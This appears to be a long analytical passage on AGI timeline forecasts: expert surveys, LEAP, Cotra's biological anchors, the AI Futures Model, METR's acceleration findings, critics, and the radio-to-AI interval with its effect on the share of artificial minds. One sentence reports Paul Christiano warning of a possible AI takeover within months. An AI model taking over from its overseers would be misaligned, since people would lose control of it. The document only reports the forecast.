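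This date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, which is odd because LEAP's threshold is lower and its members answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. The conditions in the two questions may explain part of the difference. HLMI requires only that machines could do the work, and the question assumes that science continues undisturbed. LEAP's question requires that a company sell the system and that most of a panel agree it qualifies. People who have argued about the meaning of AGI for years may be slow to agree. LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, whereas everyone in the AI Impacts survey had published AI research.

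The panel also estimated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will reach the top level, which is comparable to the rise of humans. The last figure is perhaps the most relevant in the survey to the post-biological thesis, which predicts a change on that scale.

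Superforecasters now consider an early date for AGI much more likely. In 2022 the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters gave AGI a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. Forecasts from LEAP's superforecasters now imply a little over 40% by 2050, roughly double the earlier figure, but only 80% by 2100. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different questions and not exactly the same people. But it suggests that these forecasters have mainly changed their minds about when AGI will come, since most of them already thought in 2022 that it would come this century.

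Superforecasters and the general public may need to revise their forecasts more than AI experts, since Todd found that they underestimated recent progress by more. LEAP's eighth wave, for example, asked what length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, new test results showed a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

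An error over eight months is an imperfect guide to the error in a forecast for 2050. AI has improved fastest at software tasks with clear measures of success, but LEAP's definition of AGI also covers occupations in which success is much harder to measure. Still, the panelists' recent mistakes have mostly been in one direction, which is some reason to suspect that their AGI dates are too late as well.

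## Forecasts from computing power and capability trends

Surveys and panels collect predicted dates but not the reasoning behind them. Some forecasters instead build a model in which every assumption is a number that anyone can inspect and change. Most of these models estimate how much computation it takes to train an AI that reaches some milestone, project how much computation developers will have each year, and find the year in which developers will have enough.

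Developers can train more capable models by using more hardware or better algorithms. Forecasters combine the two into **effective compute**, the amount of hardware computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computation as before, and its new algorithms need only a quarter as much computation to reach the same ability, its effective compute is 40 times as large.

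If a milestone needs 10,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and effective compute grows tenfold each year, developers will have enough in four years. Because growth is exponential, they would need only two more years if the true requirement were 100 times larger. An error in the growth rate matters more. If effective compute only triples each year, reaching the original requirement takes more than eight years, and a requirement 100 times larger adds about another four.

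### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known early model is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. No system in 2020 came close to that, so Cotra estimated the computation needed to train one from biology, the only known source of general intelligence. She estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and derived the training computation in six ways, which she called anchors. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it.

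| Anchor | What sets the cost of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain performs by about age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
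| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that training costs more than any of these.

The lifetime anchor is 10^24 operations, which is 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The evolution anchor is about 10^41 operations. The three horizon anchors lie between them, carry 65% of the weight, and rely on machine learning as well as biology. Cotra based the network's size on the brain and estimated its training data from how data needs had grown with size in existing networks. A network that gets feedback only after weeks learns less from the same amount of computation, so training with a longer horizon takes more computation.

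Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that the largest training budget would grow until it reached 1% of US GDP. Her median forecast was about 2050, and Sarma and colleagues describe the probability she gave to the 2030s and 2040s as substantial.

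Under those assumptions, cheaper hardware and better algorithms together increase the effective computing power a dollar buys tenfold about every four years. The 17 powers of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors therefore span about 70 years. Faster growth shortens that range and makes the median earlier. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough. According to Sarma and colleagues, running such models on newer trends in algorithms and computing gives a central estimate of around 2030.

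Brains and evolution may still be poor guides to how much computation it takes to train a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, argued in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is little help in estimating the amount the other needs. He added that a new algorithm could make the old estimate irrelevant. Moravec had compared computers with brains in 1988 and expected a supercomputer to match a human by about 2010.

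Cotra does not assume that machines must learn as brains do. The anchors in her report give a range of estimates for the computing power needed, with evolution near the top. Evolution produced human intelligence with roughly that much computation and no planning, so engineers, who can plan, should seldom need more. This is a fair defense of the range, but the median also depends on how much weight Cotra gave each anchor, which was her judgment, and progress since 2020 has been faster than she assumed.

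### Task lengths in the AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model. Its main authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had both worked on *AI 2027*. The model still projects effective compute, but it estimates how much is needed by extending trends in what AI systems can do, rather than from biology. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, the model simulates how AI speeds up its own development.

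The original version relied on task time horizons from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI. If the AI succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives a horizon of about 6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. During 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

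To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. When the model came out, Kokotajlo chose three years and Lifland about 125. These numbers are less than five and a half doublings apart, or about two and a half years at the doubling time of five and a half months that they then assumed. Their medians for the Automated Coder, late 2029 and early 2032, were about that far apart, although their other assumptions differed too.

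A bigger problem is whether each doubling takes as long as the last. In a discussion below AI Futures Project's announcement of the model, a reader trained in physics objected to its assumption that the horizon grows faster than exponentially. Kokotajlo defended the assumption with a simple picture. An AI and a person work on the same task. The AI begins 10 points ahead because it knows more, but it then gains 4 points an hour while the person gains 5. The person catches up after 10 hours, which is roughly the AI's time horizon. In general:

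time horizon = the AI's head start ÷ (the person's rate − the AI's rate)

If the AI's rate improves to 4.5 points an hour, the horizon becomes 20 hours. At 4.9 it is 100 hours, and at 5 the person never catches up. Small, steady improvements in the AI can therefore make the horizon infinite.

The reader answered that both people and machines gain less from each extra hour on a hard problem, and that no finite machine has an infinite horizon. An Automated Coder would not need one anyway, since a software engineer might spend only ten years of a career on engineering. Kokotajlo agreed that the straight lines were a simplification but said that curves lead to the same conclusion. He also said that the reader's approach of using an ordinary exponential with a lower requirement was reasonable and that the model allows it.

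Lifland's median for an AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 by January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then cut its estimate of the current doubling time of the METR horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, because new models had kept up the fast pace of the previous two years. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also lowered his required horizon from three years to one. His median for the Automated Coder moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030.

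### A date from coding speed

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted an alternative to time horizons because nobody could say what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. They gave the most weight to the coding speedup.

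A simple version of the speedup method tracks the speedup minus 1, since a speedup of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work 2x as fast with AI, that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20x speedup, and that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

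The evidence for these inputs is uneven. A METR study found speedups of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Staff there had reported 1.25x seven months earlier, so the speedup minus 1 had risen from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this doubling time to five months, partly because one of the models in the comparison was unusually strong and partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

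Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Assumption | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current speedup is 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current speedup is 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling takes 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

The seemingly large disagreement between METR's study and Anthropic's survey moves the forecast date by less than two years. The doubling time has a larger effect, and the evidence for it is weaker. That evidence comes mainly from employees who rated their own productivity a few times over less than a year. The doubling time would still be about right if they exaggerated by the same proportion each time, but if they grew more enthusiastic with each new model, their ratings would overstate the growth.

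In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more kinds of coding task, and automated research makes effective compute grow faster. The fuller text of AI Futures Project's August update also explains the revenue method, which relates the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. AI Futures Project guesses what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, then estimates when AI will reach the corresponding score. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

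Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, coding speed and revenue. This made him somewhat more confident, since he had chosen the inputs before seeing the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods feed into the same projection of effective compute and one person chose all the inputs. The authors admit that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

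### The August dates for an Automated Coder

Each author then adjusted the model's output for things it leaves out. Lifland and colleagues gave these forecasts in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

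The three agree fairly well on the earliest plausible date for an Automated Coder but hardly at all on the latest. Lifland suspects that the model contains undiscovered mistakes and that a shortage of good training data could slow progress. When *AI 2027* came out, he had similarly adjusted the earlier model's date for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and by August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. Halstead also considered the new model too confident, and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

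None of these dates is for AGI itself, because a company could automate all its programming while people still chose the research questions, judged the results and did every job outside software. The dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate delay would make them too early.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the authors replaced their forecasts because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an investigation by researchers who had seen the company's internal evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because, as METR discloses,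 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own model had given such a speedup a less than 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the earliest dates.

The November forecasts concern two later milestones. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but does not have to do physical work. TED-AI is the forecasts' definition of AGI. It is a demanding definition, because a system could match people across most cognitive work without beating the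 best of them.

The updated forecast used only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In half of those, the Superhuman AI Researcher arrived by February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May moved the date later, because that implies slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations. Simpler calculations that extend recent trends gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

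All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so their median dates fall on both sides of the end of 2027. As in August, they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published in a hurry, warned that the modeling might contain errors, and could not work out why the earlier model had been wrong.

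Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the investigation, reached a similar view. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Her 2020 report had put the median for transformative AI near 2050.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people were reacting to news they should have absorbed months before, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was moving.

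### The case for longer timelines

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in detail against the November dates. He had first written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew uncomfortable with it.

Tadepalli also questions the size of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models, and he doubts that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3x.

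The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total effect, because the researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Lowering the starting value from 2x to 1.3x in Kokotajlo's simple calculation delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by only about nine months.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic progressed faster because it ran more experiments. METR ruled out extra computing power for training as a large part of the explanation, but not extra computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power for experiments when they become more productive. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.24. That would leave a factor of 1.6 of METR's twofold acceleration for everything else. Tadepalli expects that experiments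 mattered as much as AI assistance, but that would require Anthropic to have expanded them considerably more than in Greenblatt's example.

Tadepalli's most important objection, which would hold even if METR's numbers were exactly right, is to the AI Futures Model's assumption that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to an AI that beats experts at everything. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research, not this later step, which people who expect AGI much later usually dispute. An automated researcher can run thousands of experiments on computers, but to become good at managing a factory or negotiating a treaty, it may need data that people can collect only slowly, in the outside world. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but doesn't commit to it, and he argues against a 2027 date without arguing for one decades away.

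Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, he differs from Lifland mainly in that he trusts benchmark scores less as a guide to progress toward machines that can do everything. Benchmark tasks tend to have clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves many tasks in parallel and millions of lines of code.

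Revenue is harder to explain on this view, because customers pay for useful work, not test scores. Participants in the survey of 2025 forecasts expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of that year, and it reached $30.4 billion. But much of what customers buy is help with programming, the kind of work AI does best. Strong sales of coding tools are good evidence that an Automated Coder is close, but much weaker evidence about law, medicine or management. A forecaster could therefore expect an Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

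## Calculating the interval from radio to AI

The radio-to-AI interval, T, is the forecast year minus 1895. The table lists T for eight median forecasts, ordered from earliest to latest.

| Forecast date | Milestone | Source | T in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2027 | TED-AI: better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 132 |
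| May 2028 | Automated Coder: a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's simple calculation in Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | 133 |
| November 2030 | General AI: one system passes four tests, including assembling a model car | Metaculus, mid-2026 or later | 135 |
| 2032 | General AI, as above | Metaculus, March 2026 | 137 |
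| 2047 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 152 |
| 2050 | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, 2026 | 155 |
| 2060 | HLMI, as above | Grace and colleagues, 2022 survey | 165 |
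| 2116 | Full automation of labor: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 221 |

An Automated Coder is not AGI, so if Kokotajlo's date is right, T could continue past May 2028. Full automation of labor requires much more than AGI, since it includes every physical job.

LEAP's AGI is an easier milestone than HLMI but has a later forecast date, so some of the variation in T comes from who answered and how the question was worded.

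A range of 130 to 160 years corresponds to AGI dates between 2025 and 2055. It depends on starting in 1895 and using recent medians, since the 2022 survey alone gives 165 years. It also depends on ending the interval when machines can do people's tasks. Waiting until they can fill every occupation adds 69 years in the 2023 survey. The forecasts are also conditional on science continuing without major disruption, in the AI Impacts surveys, and on AGI arriving before 2100, in LEAP. Someone who rejected one of these choices could defend a T of 165 or even 221 years without disagreeing about how fast AI is improving.

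The surveys and Metaculus forecasts imply values of T from 135 to about 175 years, a narrower range than headlines about AGI might suggest. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave the 2022 survey's HLMI date as 2059, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The later paper gave the 2022 date as 2060. The surveys therefore imply a T of 166 years in 2016, 164 or 165 in 2022, and 152 in 2023. Metaculus's median implied about 175 years in 2020. Since 2023 it has implied 135 to 138 years, including in October 2025, when the median was June 2033.

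### Where the count starts

Other starting points are defensible. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in his laboratory in 1887, though he did not use them to send messages. Marconi's signals crossed the Atlantic in 1901, and regular public broadcasting began around 1920.

| Start of the count | Years passed by 2026 | T if AGI arrives in 2030 | T if 2047 | T if 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
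| 1887, Hertz's experiments | 139 | 143 | 160 | 173 |
| 1895, Marconi's early transmissions | 131 | 135 | 152 | 165 |
| 1901, first transatlantic signal | 125 | 129 | 146 | 159 |
| 1920, public broadcasting | 106 | 110 | 127 | 140 |

Hertz's experiments and the start of broadcasting are 33 years apart, while Metaculus's latest date for general AI and LEAP's date for AGI are 20 years apart. The choice of radio milestone can therefore change T more than the choice between these two forecasts.

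The year 1895 fits the definition of T best, because T begins with a species' first use of radio. But the argument also assumes that a species becomes detectable at that point, and Marconi's first equipment reached only a few kilometers. Anyone who cares mainly about detection has good reason to prefer 1920 or later. Starting in 1920 shortens the range from 130 to 160 years to 105 to 135 years.

### The 131 years that have already passed

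If no existing system counts as AGI, T for Earth is at least 131 years. Some forecasts are close to that minimum. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, which would make T at most 132 years. According to the same article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would make T at most 135. Even if GPT-4 was already AGI when OpenAI released it in March 2023, T would be 128 years.

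Because T starts in 1895, even a large change in an AGI forecast has only a modest effect on it. Moving AGI from 2060 to 2030 cuts T from 165 years to 135, or by 18%. Measured from 2026, the same change cuts the remaining wait from 34 years to 4, or by 88%. The 88% matters to a government preparing for AGI, but the argument from radio to AI depends on the 18%. AGI would have had to arrive in the late 1970s for T to be half of the 165 years that the 2022 survey implied.

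The limit also makes the uncertainty lopsided. In the latest Metaculus reading, the median T is 135 years and the interquartile range is 133 to 141. In the October 2025 reading, the median was 138 and the range was 133 to 150, so the upper end has since fallen by nine years while the lower end has not changed.

### Allowing for AGI that never arrives

LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Removing that assumption moves the median to the late 2050s, and the panel's dates for a 25%, 50% and 75% chance (2039, 2050 and 2065) allow a closer estimate. The chance of AGI by a given year is:

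chance by that year = 0.8 × chance by that year if AGI arrives before 2100

The left side reaches 50% when the last term reaches 62.5%, halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. Linear interpolation puts this around the middle of 2057, so T is about 162 years. This is seven years longer than the 155 in the table and slightly outside the range of 130 to 160.

The straight line between 2050 and 2065 is an assumption. The experts put a quarter of the probability in the 11 years before 2050 and another quarter in the 15 years after it, so probability accumulates more slowly over the later period. A curve that slows smoothly would reach 62.5% a little sooner, in late 2056. Whatever the curve's shape, the date would fall between 2050 and 2065, so T would be between 155 and 170 years.

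A more serious weakness is that the 80% and the three dates are separate medians, which the calculation combines as if one expert had given all four. The expert with the median answer on whether AGI will arrive may not have the median answer on when, and the experts who doubt that it will arrive this century may also be the ones who expect it latest.

The result also depends on the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century. With the same dates, a 90% chance would give a median of 2053, and a 70% chance would give a median of about 2063. Below 50%, there would be no median before 2100.

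The other 20% covers different outcomes. AGI might arrive in 2120, in which case T would be 225 years and the argument from radio to AI would still hold. It might also never arrive. T would then have no end, and the premise that a species soon builds thinking machines would be false for the only species anyone has observed. Finally, a system might meet LEAP's definition while half the panel refused to call it AGI.

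T also has no mean if AGI might never arrive. If a forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving, the median T is 145 years, but the mean is undefined. Excluding the 10% gives a mean of 145 years, the same as for a forecaster who is certain of 2040, so this mean doesn't reflect the first forecaster's doubt.

In an older survey, the choice between median and mean changes T by 41 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports when 170 people, surveyed in 2012 and 2013, expected machines to be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never". For a 50% chance, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081, so T is 145 years using the median and 186 using the mean. In a group of that size, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 adds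 about 17 years to the mean but hardly moves the median.

Even the mean of 2081 excludes the seven people who said the chance would never reach 50%. The figures for a 90% chance exclude another 28 answers of "never".

"Never" was once a common answer. Müller and Bostrom also report a poll from a 2006 conference marking 50 years of AI research. Of 123 people, 50 said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said that it would take more than 50 years. The median answer implied a T of more than 161 years. LEAP's experts are much more confident, but they answered a question about work. Simulating every aspect of a mind is a stricter test than doing its work, so the difference does not show directly how opinion about AGI has changed.

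### How wrong past forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The available evidence concerns nearer events, where most of the recent errors were underestimates of progress.

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The leaders of AI companies were the main exception to the general pattern, because they were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that such leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If the expected wait from 2025 to 2029 took three times as long, AGI would arrive in 2037 and T would be 142 years. Applying a rule about months to a forecast of several years is risky, but the result is still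 well within the range of 130 to 160 years.

Todd's own predictions were mostly too slow. For example, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and scored 94% in September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. Many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress would last. Todd also did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so steady progress can produce increasingly large gains in points.

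LEAP's experts made a similar error about programming. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of hard coding problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, which makes the miss look worse than it was. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them.

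The most striking miss is in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the December 2024 survey, in which the 2054 date was for solving an open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems with a $1 million prize each. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found. The solution came in less than two years, instead of the roughly 29 that the researchers expected. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

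Some forecasters were closer. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger gives forecasts of 81% for the most optimistic quarter of the panel and 30% for the least optimistic. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 100%. The optimists' penalty is then 0.04 and the pessimists' is 0.49. The difference is large, but a single question cannot show who is better at forecasting AGI.

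Even the 28-year error about mathematics looks smaller on the scale of T, which counts from 1895. Researchers expected the solution in year 159 and it came in year 131, so their figure was 21% too high. The survey's HLMI date of 2047 cannot be 28 years too late, because 2019 has already passed without HLMI. Even if HLMI arrived in 2026, the survey's T would fall by only 21 years, from 152 to 131, or 14%.

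Errors in the other direction have no such limit, and there are plenty of examples. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five of them by September 2026. The one success was a prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were all too early:

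- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training new ones.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.

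Hinton's prediction fails the site's test because the number of US radiologists grew by 17%, from 30,723 to 36,024. But that test is about jobs, and T ends when machines can do the work, even if hospitals don't allow it. The site also selects the most publicized predictions, so predictions that were too early are probably more common in its sample than among all forecasts. Todd's sample has the opposite problem because it covers a period in which progress sped up.

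A detailed scenario gives a better measure of how early an aggressive forecast can be. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the pace of events as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means events are taking twice as long. They estimated about 65% for its numerical predictions, then raised this to about 75% in July with more data. In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%.

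The scenario spans 33 months, from its publication to the end of 2027. At 90% of that pace it would take about 37 months, and at 70% about 47, so superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. These pace estimates are a self-assessment, but even the slower one adds little more than a year to T. Some things have moved faster than in the scenario, where the leading AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then. Lifland and colleagues calculate that by November AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario.

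Forecasters can also underestimate one kind of progress while overestimating another. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, participants expected AI to score 62% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, where it scored 82%, and 88% on a set of software repairs, where it scored 80.9%, according to Epoch AI. A model that predicts what AI will do from projected computing power could contain both kinds of error, which would partly cancel.

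Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 37 or 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023, so the expected date moved earlier each time. This doesn't fit the familiar complaint that experts always put human-level AI about 25 years away. If the complaint were true, the forecast value of T would grow by a year every year, and the surveys would be useless for estimating it.

### What a deliberate pause would add

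Many AGI forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although some forecasters want a slowdown. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues urged the whole industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and urged governments to follow with an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also wants a pause until developers are much better at controlling their systems and protecting them from theft or misuse.

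The table starts from AGI in 2030, which would make T 135 years, and shows how different delays would change T. The arithmetic is the same whether people delay AGI deliberately or forecasters were too optimistic.

| Delay | Comparable to | New T | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | *AI 2027* running at 70% of its pace | 136 | 1% |
| 3 years | The rise in Metaculus's median during 2025 | 138 | 2% |
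| 20 years | A long international pause | 155 | 15% |
| 69 years | The gap between HLMI and full automation in the 2023 survey | 204 | 51% |
| 100 years | A ban that lasts for several generations | 235 | 74% |

A 20-year pause would be a great political achievement and might decide whether AGI goes well for the people alive at the time, but it would change T by less than the choice between 1895 and 1920 as the starting year. If it delayed AGI from 2047, the 2023 survey's date, to 2067, T would increase by 13%.

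The delay might also be shorter than the pause. If a treaty stopped companies from training more capable models but chips kept getting cheaper, developers could make up some of the lost time once the treaty ended. They would make up less if it also restricted chips and research. A pause could last so long that people lost the skills or the wish to continue, and AGI might never arrive.

A ban would have to hold for about 1,200 years to make T ten times as long. Dick's estimate that biological technological civilizations last on the order of a thousand years would fit Earth's T only if AGI arrived around 2895.

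## How the interval affects the expected share of artificial minds

Suppose an astronomer picks a year at random from one civilization's technological history, which runs from its first use of radio to the end of its last machine. If machines replace their makers as soon as AGI exists, that history consists of T biological years followed by M artificial ones. The chance of picking a biological year is then:

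biological share = T ÷ (T + M)

The odds in favor of machines are M to T. This formula overstates those odds if makers and machines coexist for a long time after AGI, because it leaves out the biological years that coexistence would add.

Two earlier figures are cases of this formula. Shostak's 1.5% comes from a T of 150 years and an M of 9,850 years. Dick's one in a million comes from a T of 1,000 years and an M of a billion years. Replacing Dick's 1,000 years with 135 gives about one in 7.4 million.

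### Thirty years off the interval

Moving the arrival of AGI from 2060 to 2030 cuts T from 165 years to 135. The table shows how this changes the biological share for four values of M.

| M in years | Biological share if T = 165 | Biological share if T = 135 | Odds favoring machines, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 57% | 0.61 and 0.74 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 12% | 6.1 and 7.4 to 1 |
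| 1 million | 0.0165% | 0.0135% | 6,100 and 7,400 to 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000165% | 0.0000135% | 6.1 million and 7.4 million to 1 |

The odds rise by a factor of 1.22 (165 ÷ 135) in every row because M cancels. Even the full range of T in the earlier table of forecasts, 132 to 221 years, changes the odds by a factor of only 1.67.

The 30 years matter most, in percentage points, when the machines last about as long as their makers did. The largest drop in the biological share is five points, from 52.5% to 47.5%, at an M of 149 years. The earlier date can turn a biological majority into an artificial one only if M is between 135 and 165 years.

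Nobody knows M nearly that precisely. The closest published range is for L, the detectable lifetime of a civilization in the Drake equation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives L a lower bound of 50 years and an upper bound of between one and ten billion years, a spread of about 8.3 powers of ten. The change in T amounts to less than a tenth of one power of ten. L is not the same as M, but there is no obvious reason M would be better known.

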